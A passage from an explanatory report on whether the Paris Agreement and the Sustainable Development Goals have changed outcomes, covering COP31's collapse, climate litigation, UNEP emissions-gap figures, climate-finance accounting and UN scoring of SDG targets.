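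The United States faced no penalty under the treaty for withdrawing. It lost its vote, but the treaty's decision-making body doesn't hold votes, and it no longer has to report or answer questions. It sent no delegation to the 2026 climate conference, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. Returning may be harder this time, because only members of the parent climate convention can join the Paris Agreement, and the United States is leaving that too. American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention without a new vote in the Senate, which approved it in 1992.

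Canada left the Kyoto Protocol to avoid a financial penalty, but the United States left the Paris Agreement even though it faced none. Removing the penalties made it easier for countries to join, but did not guarantee that a government hostile to the agreement would stay.

### What one country can block

The parties could, in principle, give the committee more power or set standards for what an NDC must contain. But they decide by consensus, so any one of nearly 200 governments can block a decision. The convention's draft rules of procedure include a provision on voting, but governments have failed to agree on it since their first conference in 1995. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations at the 2026 conference, said that changing the consensus rule would itself require consensus, as quoted in National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit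 decision-making*.

That conference, COP31, took place in Antalya, Turkey, in November. Daily Sabah reports that governments adopted 46 decisions there, on matters such as carbon markets and the fund that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change. They did not adopt the overarching political statement, or "cover decision", that Turkey and Australia had proposed as the Antalya Pact. The draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 °C but did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in Dubai to move away from them. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers have long resisted such wording. The talks overran by about two days. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* reports that the European Union (EU), Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize rejected the text, and that the conference president, Murat Kurum, told the closing session it had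 not been adopted. No climate conference had ended this way since Copenhagen in 2009.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. Many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though it gave them little on finance, and the EU threatened to walk out, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports the EU's reply that consensus does not in itself justify a weak outcome. Either way, the veto was as useful to governments that wanted a stronger text as to those that wanted a weaker one.

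A cover decision is mostly a statement of intent, and the Paris Agreement and all earlier decisions remain in force without it. Some less noticed failures at Antalya probably matter more for holding countries to their pledges. Governments could not agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, which might have made the plans easier to compare. They also could not agree on the work programme for cutting emissions. *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (Down To Earth, 2026) quotes the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank, as saying that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft on the work programme. Both items move automatically to the next conference, in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

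Adaptation finance had a similar problem. In Belém the year before, governments had promised to triple it by 2035. In Antalya they failed to agree on a baseline or on how to track progress, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) explains. Until they agree on the figure to be tripled, nobody can show that they have broken the promise.

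Panama has called for decisions by simple majority. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, defended consensus as the method that had produced the Paris Agreement, though by the end of the conference he wanted outside advice on reform. Majority voting would make it easier to pass stricter rules, but outvoted countries could still ignore them or leave. Willing governments can also act without the rest. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 signed up in Antalya to a global target, also voluntary, of meeting 35 per cent of final energy use with electricity by 2035.

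### Taking governments to court

Judges can examine things that the compliance committee can't, including whether a country's target is adequate. The International Court of Justice did this in general terms in its 2025 opinion. It also held that the ordinary law on states' responsibility for wrongful acts still applies, rejecting some large emitters' argument that the climate treaties had replaced it. If the court had accepted that argument, a state harmed by another's breach of the Paris Agreement would have had little to turn to except the agreement's own weak procedures. The court said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action against emissions, including through fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies.

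The opinion does not bind states because it answered a legal question from the UN General Assembly, so the judges had no defendant to give orders to. Article 24 of the Paris Agreement carries over a clause from the parent convention that lets parties accept the Court's jurisdiction over climate disputes in advance, but only a few have made any declaration under it.

National courts have gone further, most famously in the Netherlands. In June 2015, in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda, the district court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Officials had expected existing policies to cut emissions by 14 to 17 per cent. The government lost two appeals, the second in the Supreme Court in December 2019.

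The government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam about five years early because of the case, and Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level, just enough to comply. The pandemic and a mild winter probably made the difference, since government forecasters in late 2019 still expected a cut of about 23 per cent. Emissions rose again in 2021, to about 24 per cent below the 1990 level. The ruling clearly changed Dutch policy, but it explains only part of the gap between the first forecast and the 2020 figure.

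Urgenda won its first judgment before the Paris Agreement existed. The Supreme Court based its decision on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It took the 25 per cent figure from scientific reports and earlier climate negotiations, which had repeatedly called for rich countries to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. Judges find it harder to issue such an order when no agreed figure exists. In November 2024 an appeal court in The Hague held that the oil company Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but overturned an order to cut them by 45 per cent because it found no scientific consensus on the percentage that should apply to a single company.

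## How far are countries from the climate goal, and has the Paris Agreement made a difference?

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has compared the world's emissions with its climate targets every year since 2010. In its latest *Emissions Gap Report*, published in October 2026, UNEP put 2025 greenhouse gas emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Warming could reach 2.8 °C by 2100 if current policies continue (*UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, Mail & Guardian, 2026).

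The 2025 total was about 0.1 billion tonnes lower than the year before, but that doesn't mean emissions have peaked. The estimate could be wrong by 5.5 billion tonnes in either direction, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Fossil fuel emissions rose, and the total fell only because land-use emissions dropped, partly due to a milder year for wildfires. Growth has slowed, though, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

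### The distance to the goal

Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research organisations, publishes its own projections in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). They are close to UNEP's, but the two sets are not fully independent because UNEP uses some of the tracker's data.

| Assumption | Warming by 2100, UNEP | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current policies continue | 2.8 °C | 2.7 °C |
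| Countries meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Countries also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1 °C | 2.1 °C |

A net-zero target is a country's promise to emit no more than it removes from the air, usually by mid-century. If governments also kept the long-term promises they have announced but not formally submitted, the tracker's projection would fall to 1.9 °C. All these numbers are the middle of a wide range. For current policies, the tracker's range is 2.2 to 3.4 °C.

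UNEP used to measure pledges against a path on which warming would pass 1.5 °C by less than 0.1 °C. In 2026 it concluded that no such path was left, and switched to the path with the lowest overshoot still possible. On the new path, warming has a 66 per cent chance of peaking at no more than 1.7 to 1.8 °C, and about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. To follow this path, emissions would have to fall 18 per cent from their 2025 level by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. If countries kept all their current pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035.

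The 45 per cent figure is uncertain, with a range of 30 to 60 per cent. The path also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere this century, roughly eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate, and nobody knows whether that can be done. Every five years of emissions at the present level raises the peak temperature by about 0.1 °C.

Changing the path made the shortfall look smaller. If countries kept every pledge in full, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the new path, compared with 25 billion tonnes above the old one. The shortfall is 9 billion tonnes smaller because the new path starts its cuts in 2025 instead of 2020 and allows more warming along the way, not because of anything governments did. To keep warming below 2 °C, countries would need to cut 6 billion tonnes more in 2035 than they have pledged.

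### Weak pledges and unkept pledges

All of those 16 billion tonnes belong to the ambition gap, because the calculation assumes that all countries meet their pledges. For UNEP's 2025 report, Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, give both the ambition gap and the implementation gap in tonnes for 2030. The figures below use the old 1.5 °C path and include conditional pledges, which poorer countries will carry out only if they receive outside help.

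| Billion tonnes in 2030 | Counting the US pledge | Without the US pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambition gap, from pledges to the 1.5 °C path | 18 | 20 |
| Implementation gap, from current policies to pledges | 7 | 5 |
| Both gaps together | 25 | 25 |

The ambition gap is much larger than the implementation gap. If an authority could have made every country meet its pledge, that would have closed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the total gap to 1.5 °C. For the looser 2 °C limit, the ambition gap shrinks to 10 billion tonnes with the US pledge and 12 billion without it, but it is still larger than the implementation gap.

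The table also shows why the implementation gap seemed to narrow in the 2026 report. The United States had pledged far deeper cuts than its policies would deliver, so it accounted for a large part of the gap. Once it left the Paris Agreement, UNEP replaced its pledge with a projection of what its policies would achieve. This moved about 2 billion tonnes from the implementation gap to the ambition gap and left the distance to the goal unchanged. Mail & Guardian reports that, apart from this change, governments had made little overall progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

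The same would happen in the earlier example of two countries, where B pledged to emit 50 million tonnes but emitted 70 million. If B withdrew its pledge, the implementation gap of 20 million tonnes would disappear and the ambition gap would grow from 30 million to 50 million. Anyone who judged the agreement by how well its members kept their promises would conclude that it had improved.

Unkept promises matter more over a longer period. By UNEP's figures, meeting the pledges for 2030 and 2035 would reduce projected warming by only 0.2 °C, but also meeting the net-zero targets would reduce it by another 0.5 °C. Warming under current policies is projected to exceed the 1.5 °C goal by 1.3 °C, so promises without policies behind them account for about half the gap over the whole century. Most net-zero targets fall around 2050, when few of the politicians who set them will still be in office.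 Enforcement would be most valuable for these targets, but it is hard to see how anyone could enforce them today, since no government can yet have missed a target for 2050.

The two gaps are also linked. Governments might promise less if they expected penalties, as Barrett argues, or promise more if they could rely on others to do their part. The share of the shortfall due to broken pledges is therefore only a rough guide to what enforcement could achieve.

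### Why another UN report gives a smaller cut

A week after UNEP's report, the UN's climate secretariat published a summary of the NDCs, calculating that the pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if poorer countries also met their conditional targets. Newspapers reported that the pledges amounted to a tenth of what the world needed. UNEP's figures of 11 to 15 per cent, against a required 45 per cent, put the share at roughly a quarter to a third.

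Most of the difference comes from the starting year. The secretariat measures cuts from 2019, as The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) notes, while UNEP now measures them from 2025, when emissions were higher. If emissions grew by the recent average of 0.8 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, they were about 56 billion tonnes in 2019. UNEP's cut of 11 to 15 per cent from 2025 would then equal roughly 7 to 11 per cent from 2019, close to the secretariat's result.

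Differences in coverage may explain some of the rest. The secretariat worked from the new plans of 154 parties, which account for 71 per cent of global emissions, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The year before, it had estimated a cut of 10 per cent, but it had to model the many plans that had not yet arrived, and it still counted the United States.

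The two bodies also compare the pledges with different requirements. The secretariat's report uses a 60 per cent cut from 2019 levels by 2035, which older scenarios from the UN's climate science panel required for a 1.5 °C path that UNEP now considers lost. "A tenth" therefore fairly describes how far the pledges fall short of the original aim, while UNEP's comparison describes how far they fall short of the best outcome still available.

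### Who is on course for their own targets?

The G20 group of large economies produces about three-quarters of the world's emissions. In its latest count, UNEP found that six G20 members will probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets with current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The year before, it counted seven on course and nine likely to fall short, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*.

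The list is a poor guide to which countries are doing most about climate change. India's target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so it can meet the target while its total emissions rise, as UNEP expects them to. In the 2025 report, Russia and Türkiye were on course to emit less than they had pledged, which suggests that their pledges were easy to meet. Britain and Canada were on course to miss their targets, but Britain's is among the most demanding of any large economy. The members with the best compliance are often those that promised least, which fits the argument made by Downs and his colleagues.

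Mexico was the only G20 member to raise its 2030 target in the latest round of plans. All G20 members except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States have submitted targets for 2035. The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) reports that the plans submitted since UNEP's previous report barely changed projected warming. UNEP's projected warming under countries' pledges rose from 2.3–2.5 °C to 2.6 °C because of the US withdrawal and new estimates of past emissions.

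### Warming projections since 2015

The usual evidence that the Paris Agreement has had an effect is the fall in projected warming. Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress* shows that, just before the Paris conference, existing policies were estimated to lead to 3.6 °C of warming by 2100. The estimate was 2.7 °C by 2021 and 2.7 °C again in November 2026. A difference of 0.9 °C would spare people a great deal of harm. But almost all of the improvement came in the first six years, and the third round of pledges, which was supposed to go further than the second, hardly changed the outlook.

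The improvement should be measured within one series of projections, because starting figures differ. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) credits the agreement with a "pivotal" role and projects warming of just below 4 °C under the policies of 2015, which makes the improvement look larger. Its abstract gives 3 to 3.5 °C as the starting point, probably because it refers to pledges rather than policies. Someone who combined the highest starting figure with the lowest current one could claim an improvement of about 2 °C.

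Even within one series, part of the change comes from new methods. Climate Action Tracker warns in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) that better targets and real action don't explain all the changes in its estimates. Its projection for current policies fell by 0.1 °C in 2025, mainly because it changed how it extends China's emissions to 2100, and rose by 0.1 °C in 2026, mostly because of updated data. Year-to-year changes that small mean very little. A fall of 0.9 °C is too large to dismiss in the same way, but nobody has published how much of it comes from revised methods.

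### What else could explain the improvement?

The growth of solar and wind power is the most obvious rival explanation. Since 2015, the world's renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as UNEP's scenarios from that year projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast. Solar panels were already becoming much cheaper before the Paris conference, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories. If forecasters in 2015 underestimated how quickly prices would keep falling, their forecast of 3.6 °C was too high from the start, and some of the later fall in projected warming corrects that error and would have happened without the agreement.

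Coal and oil use has also grown more slowly than forecasters expected, partly because of cheap renewables and slower economic growth, especially in China. Chinese coal use had levelled off for a time before the agreement existed. The pandemic cut emissions sharply in 2020, in the middle of the period when the projections improved most.

National policies also explain some of the improvement, and the agreement would most likely have an effect through them. But many of these policies are older than the agreement, such as the European Union's emissions trading system, which has run since 2005. Governments also subsidise clean energy to reduce air pollution, avoid importing fuel or build up an industry, and they might have done much the same without a treaty.

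The agreement's supporters reply that these explanations are compatible. They argue that Paris gave investors and ministries a shared expectation that the world would move away from fossil fuels, which increased demand for solar panels and made them cheaper still. Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* credits the agreement with national reforms "that otherwise would not have happened". Climate Analytics, one of the two organisations behind Climate Action Tracker, knows the policies of individual countries well. But its argument is based on the order of events and expert judgement, and it does not estimate what governments would have done without the agreement.

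It also attributes the remaining shortfall to a lack of collective ambition, not to the agreement's design. This distinction is hard to maintain, because the central feature of the design was that each government decides its own ambition.

The UN made a bolder comparison in 2025, when Stiell told governments in a letter that their plans pointed to emissions about 12 per cent below 2019 levels by 2035, whereas before the agreement they had been heading for an increase of 20 to 48 per cent. According to a footnote, the second range comes from the upper three of a standard set of scenarios, which assume little or no climate policy, yet many countries already had climate policies in 2015. Stiell also credited the agreement with cuts that governments have promised but not made. The comparison is useful for showing how much the outlook has changed, but it can't show what caused the change.

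### Looking for a fair comparison

To measure the agreement's effect, researchers would need to know how emissions would have developed without it. They usually estimate a treaty's effect by comparing countries that joined with similar ones that stayed out. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, most of them within about two years, so hardly any are left for comparison. There appears to be no widely accepted estimate of how much the agreement has reduced emissions.

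The US withdrawal is weak evidence of whether the Paris Agreement affects emissions. In 2025, UNEP raised its projection of US emissions in 2030 by 1 billion tonnes, mainly because of policy reversals. The same election led to both the reversals and the withdrawal, and a president who wanted more oil and gas would presumably have dropped the policies even without a treaty to leave. Climate Action Tracker calculates that removing the US pledge and net-zero target adds 0.06 to 0.07 °C to projected warming, but the US might not have met those commitments even if it had stayed.

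There is better evidence on whether national climate policies work. UNEP's 2026 report includes an analysis of more than 220 policy evaluations. On average, policies for the electricity sector cut emissions by 9 per cent compared with what would have happened without them. Carbon taxes and emissions trading cut emissions by 5 to 13 per cent. The results varied widely by policy design and country.

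Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, studied 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 to test whether a country emitted less carbon dioxide per dollar of economic output after it passed a climate law. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them. Each new law lowered emissions per dollar of output by 0.78 per cent a year in its first three years and by 1.79 per cent a year after that. They estimated that by 2016 climate laws were cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes a year, more than the United States emitted.

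That is a surprisingly large effect, but the estimate has limits. Counting laws gives a weak law the same weight as a strong one. Governments may also find it easiest to pass climate laws when their emissions are about to fall anyway, in which case the estimate includes reductions the laws didn't cause. And the data end in the year the Paris Agreement came into force, so most of these laws were not a result of it.

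In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) first searched the records of 41 countries from 1998 to 2022 for sudden drops in emissions that ordinary economic changes couldn't explain, then checked which policies governments had introduced at about the same time. Among some 1,500 policies, they found 63 successes, which reduced emissions by a total of between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes. The method detects only large, abrupt changes, so some of the remaining policies may have reduced emissions gradually.

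These studies make it very likely that climate policies have reduced emissions, though estimates of the reduction vary considerably. They can't show how many of those policies governments adopted because of Paris. The best evidence of the agreement's influence is still individual cases, such as the Dutch ruling on Bonaire, in which judges used its temperature goal to find a government's policy inadequate. Such cases show that the agreement can change what a government has to do, but there are too few of them to account for a large part of the 0.9 °C.

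The agreement has probably made some difference, at least by giving almost every government a reason to write a climate plan, which campaigners and courts could then hold it to. It probably isn't responsible for most of the improvement, since solar power contributed so much and progress stalled so quickly. Its share can't be reliably estimated more precisely than that.

### The promise of $100 billion a year

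Money for poorer countries raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries pledged to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. In Paris they extended the pledge to 2025. They were to raise the money jointly, from public and private sources, but never agreed how much each country owed or exactly what counted as climate finance.

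The most widely used figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include most of the donors. It counted $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022, so by this count the donors reached the goal two years late.

The $100 billion promise was collective, so no single government broke it when donors fell short in 2020. Carbon Brief calculated in 2022 that the United States would have owed nearly $40 billion if donors had divided the $100 billion according to their past emissions, but it provided about $7.6 billion in 2020. The US government had never accepted that formula, and dividing the sum by national income or population would have given a different answer. Every donor could therefore agree that the total was too low and still maintain that it had paid its share.

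Critics also dispute whether the donors reached the goal in 2022. More than two-thirds of the public money that year consisted of loans, which the OECD counts at face value even though borrowers must repay them. The charity Oxfam counted only the subsidy in each loan and left out spending that it thought had little to do with the climate. It put the real value of the support at no more than $35 billion. Estimates already differed in 2015, when the OECD estimated that climate finance had averaged $57 billion a year in 2013 and 2014, and India's finance ministry replied that the only credible figure was $2.2 billion. Because there was no agreed definition of climate finance, donors could decide what to report. Reuters found in 2023 that Japan had included a loan for a coal-fired power station in Bangladesh and that Italy had included support for a chain of chocolate and ice-cream shops in Asia.

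People sometimes cite a much larger figure in the same debate, the UN's estimate of $1.9 trillion a year in climate finance for 2023 and 2024. That estimate covers investment worldwide, including what households spend on electric cars and heat pumps, and most of it has nothing to do with the promise made in Copenhagen.

In Baku in 2024, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, with rich countries "taking the lead". They again did not specify how much each country should contribute, and the United States, the largest donor economy, has since left the Paris Agreement.

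## How many Sustainable Development Goal targets are being met, and have the goals changed policy?

Each year the UN assesses whether the world is likely to meet each SDG target by 2030. The *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* scores the 139 of 169 targets that have enough data, and rates 15 per cent of them "on track or target met". Progress is moderate on another 21 per cent, which means too slow to meet them in time, and marginal on 32 per cent. Almost nothing has changed since 2015 on 17 per cent, and the world has gone backwards on the remaining 15 per cent.

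### How the UN scores a target

Every target has at least one indicator, a statistic such as the share of people with electricity. Under the method in the UN Statistics Division's *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026), the statisticians compare an indicator's latest value with its value in 2015 and calculate the average yearly change as a percentage. They assume that this rate will continue until 2030. Then they divide the change it would produce by the change that the target requires:

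ratio = (projected 2030 value − 2015 value) ÷ (target value − 2015 value)

| Ratio | Category |
| --- | --- |
| 0.95 or more | On track or target met |
| 0.50 to 0.95 | Moderate progress |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | Marginal progress |
| 0 to 0.10 | Stagnation |
| Below 0 | Regression |

Target 3.1, for example, is to reduce maternal deaths to below 70 for every 100,000 live births by 2030. The figure fell from 228 in 2015 to 197 in 2023, or about 1.8 per cent a year. At that rate, it would be about 173 in 2030. That would be a fall of 55 since 2015, about 35 per cent of the 158 required, so progress is marginal. Meeting the target would require a fall of 14.8 per cent a year from 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*.

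The "moderate" category is generous because it includes targets for which the world is on course to make only half of the required change.

Many targets contain no number. Target 3.5, for example, is to strengthen the prevention and treatment of substance abuse, and one of its indicators is how much alcohol people drink. For such targets, statisticians count an improvement of at least 2 per cent a year as on track. At 2 per cent a year, drinking would fall by about a quarter over fifteen years, but governments never agreed to aim for that.

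If a target has several indicators, the statisticians score each one from 0 to 5 and average the scores. Target 3.3 covers HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, hepatitis B and a group of tropical diseases, so the fall in HIV infections since 2015 partly offsets the rise in malaria in the average. Specialist agencies can also adjust a score. The formula put target 2.5, on the genetic diversity of crops and farm animals, on track, but experts moved it down a category because the world is still far from protecting the diversity of its livestock.

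### Why the headline figure doubled

In June 2024 the UN's press release *Achieving the SDGs* reported that only 17 per cent of targets were on track. The 2025 press release, *The Sustainable Development Goals have improved millions of lives*, gave a figure of 35 per cent, which also included targets making moderate progress. On that wider definition, the 2024 figure was also 35 per cent, so the headline figure doubled only because the UN changed which targets it counted.

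The table uses the UN's data chapter for 2024, *Unlocking the power of data for sustainable development*, the Secretary-General's *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) and the 2026 report.

| Percentage of scored targets | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On track or met | 17 | 20 | 15 |
| Moderate progress | 18 | 15 | 21 |
| Both of these together | 35 | 35 | 36 |
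| Marginal progress | 30 | 29 | 32 |
| Stagnation | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Regression | 17 | 18 | 15 |
| Number of targets scored | 135 | 137 | 139 |

Some news sites made the confusion worse. SDG News' *UN's António Guterres Warns Only 35% of Global Goals on Track* (2025), for example, described the whole 35 per cent as "on track".

The drop from 20 to 15 per cent in 2026 is weak evidence of a setback. It amounts to about six targets, and a target close to a threshold can cross it when the data change. The thresholds were the same in both years, but several of the statistics changed. For instance, the UN changed the poverty line it used from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, and it judged government spending on essential services by spending on education instead of on health and social protection.

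The 30 targets without a score add more uncertainty. About 21 of the 139 scored targets, or 15 per cent, are on track. The share of all 169 targets on track could therefore be anywhere from 12 per cent, if none of the unscored targets are on track, to 30 per cent, if all of them are. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because data are scarcest on subjects such as gender equality, climate action, and peace and justice, where there is little reason to expect better results than elsewhere. The UN's *Key Messages* for 2026 state that none of the gender equality targets is on track.

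*Methods* (2026), published by the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), warns that international statistics may not yet reflect the damage in countries at war, since statistical offices struggle to collect data during a conflict.

The SDSN, a network of universities and research institutes that the UN launched in 2012, produces a rival assessment. In its chapter *The SDG Index and Dashboards*, Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues (2026) calculate that 16.5 per cent of targets are on track and that, at current rates, the world will achieve none of the 17 goals. The comparable UN figure is 15 per cent, not 36. The match is partly luck, because the SDSN uses its own list of indicators, which includes obesity, press freedom and perceived corruption. It also sets a numerical threshold for every indicator, sometimes based on the scientific literature or the results of the best-performing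 countries. Still, it is reassuring that such different lists give nearly the same result.

The World Health Organization (WHO) warned in 2026 that the world would miss all 52 health-related targets, according to Health Policy Watch's *Zero for 52* (2026). Yet the UN's own report projects that skilled staff will attend 90 per cent of births by 2030, up from 87 per cent in 2025. Presumably the two lists of targets differ. Any count of missed targets depends a good deal on which targets are included and who decides what counts as meeting them.

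### What has improved since 2015

A country, or the world, can fall well short of a target and still improve many people's lives. About 260,000 women died from pregnancy-related causes in 2023, about 40,000 fewer than if the 2015 maternal death rate had persisted. Under the UN's formula, this improvement counts as marginal progress.

Since 2015, nearly a billion people have gained safely managed drinking water and 1.2 billion safely managed sanitation. The share of people with electricity rose from 87 to 92 per cent. More than half the world's population now has at least one form of social protection, such as a pension or child benefit, up from 43 per cent in 2015. Between 2015 and 2024, new HIV infections fell by 30 per cent and AIDS-related deaths by 35 per cent. By the end of 2025, 59 countries and territories had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease.

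Some of the UN's other success figures are less impressive than they look. The UN notes that 134 countries have met the child mortality target, but these include rich countries whose death rates were far below the limit long before the goals existed.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement the goals caused. The five indicators closest to success on the SDSN's list are mobile broadband, internet use, electricity, teenage births and new HIV infections. Phone companies had their own reasons to sell broadband, and the main international programmes against HIV began more than ten years before the SDGs.

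The goals' clearest effect may be on statistics. In 2016 the UN's database covered 115 SDG indicators, and nearly 40 per cent of the indicators on the full list had no agreed method of measurement. The database now covers 233 indicators, all with an agreed method. Without the goals, governments would have had little reason to agree on how to measure these indicators. But many national statistical offices depend on foreign aid, and in 2025 only 80 of the 135 countries carrying out a national statistical plan had fully funded it.

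### Did progress speed up when governments set goals?

Before the Sustainable Development Goals, governments had tried eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), which the UN drew up after a summit in September 2000 with a deadline of 2015. These were mostly about poverty, health and schooling in poor countries. The world met the best-known target, to halve the share of people in extreme poverty, about five years early. However, progress was measured from 1990, so it included ten years before the target was set, and much of the fall in poverty came from economic growth in China.

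A better test is whether progress sped up after 2000. In a 2018 study, John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen compared trends before and after the Millennium Development Goals were adopted. They estimated that at least 21 million more people were alive by 2015 than if the earlier trends had continued, mainly because deaths of young children and deaths from HIV and tuberculosis fell faster. Most of the lives saved were in sub-Saharan Africa. Results for hunger and drinking water were much weaker.

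Howard Friedman, however, looked for the years in which trends in the MDG indicators changed. In a 2013 paper, he found no general acceleration after 2000, and several indicators had begun to improve faster before then. Both findings can be true because a few diseases account for a very large number of deaths, so faster progress against them can save millions of people even if most indicators continue on their earlier trends.

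Neither study can establish that the MDGs caused the change. Donors founded the vaccine alliance Gavi in 2000 and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and the United States started its own large AIDS programme in 2003. Many African economies were also growing quickly, helped by debt relief and high export prices. The goals may have helped raise some of the money, but donors might have responded to the AIDS epidemic without them. As with the Paris Agreement, researchers have no comparable group of countries that stayed out.

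Since 2015, when the SDGs replaced the MDGs, progress on several of the same problems has slowed.

| Measure | 2000 | 2015 | Latest | Yearly change, 2000–2015 | Yearly change since 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths under age five, per 1,000 births | 76.7 | 42.9 | 37.4 (2024) | −3.9% | −1.5% |
| Deaths of newborns, per 1,000 births | 30.3 | 19.4 | 17.2 (2024) | −3.0% | −1.3% |
| Maternal deaths, per 100,000 births | 328 | 228 | 197 (2023) | −2.4% | −1.8% |
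| Malaria cases, per 1,000 people at risk | 79 | 59 | 64 (2024) | −1.9% | +0.9% |

Timing alone doesn't show that the MDGs caused the faster progress after 2000 or that the SDGs caused the slowdown after 2015, because much else happened in those years. Anyone who credits the MDGs on timing alone would also have to blame the SDGs. Still, the slowdown makes it hard to argue that adopting a larger set of goals is enough to speed up progress.

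### Reviews that governments write themselves

Governments regularly answer for the SDGs internationally only at the High-level Political Forum, a UN meeting held in New York each July. They may present a "voluntary national review" of their progress there, and each government decides when to report, which goals to discuss and what data to use. A minister typically speaks for ten or fifteen minutes and takes a few questions from other governments and campaign groups. Nobody grades the review or checks its figures on the forum's behalf. Even the Paris Agreement's expert reviews and compliance committee go further.

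Twenty-two governments presented reviews in 2016, and by 2025 all 193 UN members except Haiti, Myanmar and the United States had done so at least once. This high participation is consistent with the argument of Downs and his colleagues, since a review requires so little of a government.

The Committee for Development Policy, a panel of independent experts that advises the UN, found that governments usually repeated the promise to "leave no one behind" in their reviews, but far fewer explained what they would do for the people furthest behind. Governments also tended to skip awkward subjects such as inequality. Mark Elder and Ellis Newman (2023) studied the reviews of G20 countries and found long lists of policies with little information about how much money governments had put into them.

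The reviews have some value. Preparing one obliges ministries that seldom work together to compare their plans, and it gives campaigners a document to quote to their government. Some cities also write reviews. New York City sent one to the UN in 2018, although the United States has never presented one. But a government that doesn't want to act can present a flattering review, and it may not have to present another for years.

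### What 3,000 studies found about policy

The broadest evidence on whether the goals changed what governments do comes from *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Biermann et al., 2022), which assessed more than 3,000 studies from scientific journals, think tanks and research institutes, published between 2016 and April 2021. The article condenses the work of 61 scholars, also published as a book, *The Political Impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022).

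The researchers looked for changes in how people talk about development, in laws and policies, and in institutions and their funding. They found that many ministries, companies and city governments had begun using the vocabulary of the goals to describe their work, but changes to laws or budgets were rare.

*UN Sustainable Development Goals are influencing narrative, not policy* (2022), a summary on Phys.org, mentions isolated cases of stricter policies, new laws and programmes, reorganised institutions and redirected funding. Some governments created committees to coordinate their work on the goals, and some cities were more active than their national governments. More often, policymakers chose goals that suited what they were already doing, or interpreted the goals to fit.

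This is the best overview available, but it has the weaknesses of the studies it draws on. Researchers can find references to the SDGs in speeches and strategy papers much more easily than they can trace a budget decision to its cause, which may make the effect on language look larger by comparison. The goals were less than six years old when the review period ended, and a law can take longer than that to pass. Governments had also spent the last of those years dealing with the pandemic. On the other hand, a law that cites the goals might have passed without them, so even the few changes the researchers found may not all be effects of the SDGs.

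Later work has not been much more encouraging. Maya Bogers and colleagues studied the links between 276 international organisations, which the goals were supposed to bring closer together, and found that they had become more divided by subject, roughly along the lines of the 17 goals. Biermann was a co-author, so this isn't an entirely independent check. In 2023 he and other researchers proposed in *Science* that governments make some of their commitments legally binding and set more demanding targets for rich countries.

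A supporter of the goals could argue that language often changes before the law does. Campaigners talked about human rights for decades before courts began to enforce them. The same may yet happen with the SDGs, but only four years remain before the deadline, and the share of targets on track has not clearly risen since 2024.

### The American rejection and everyone else's support

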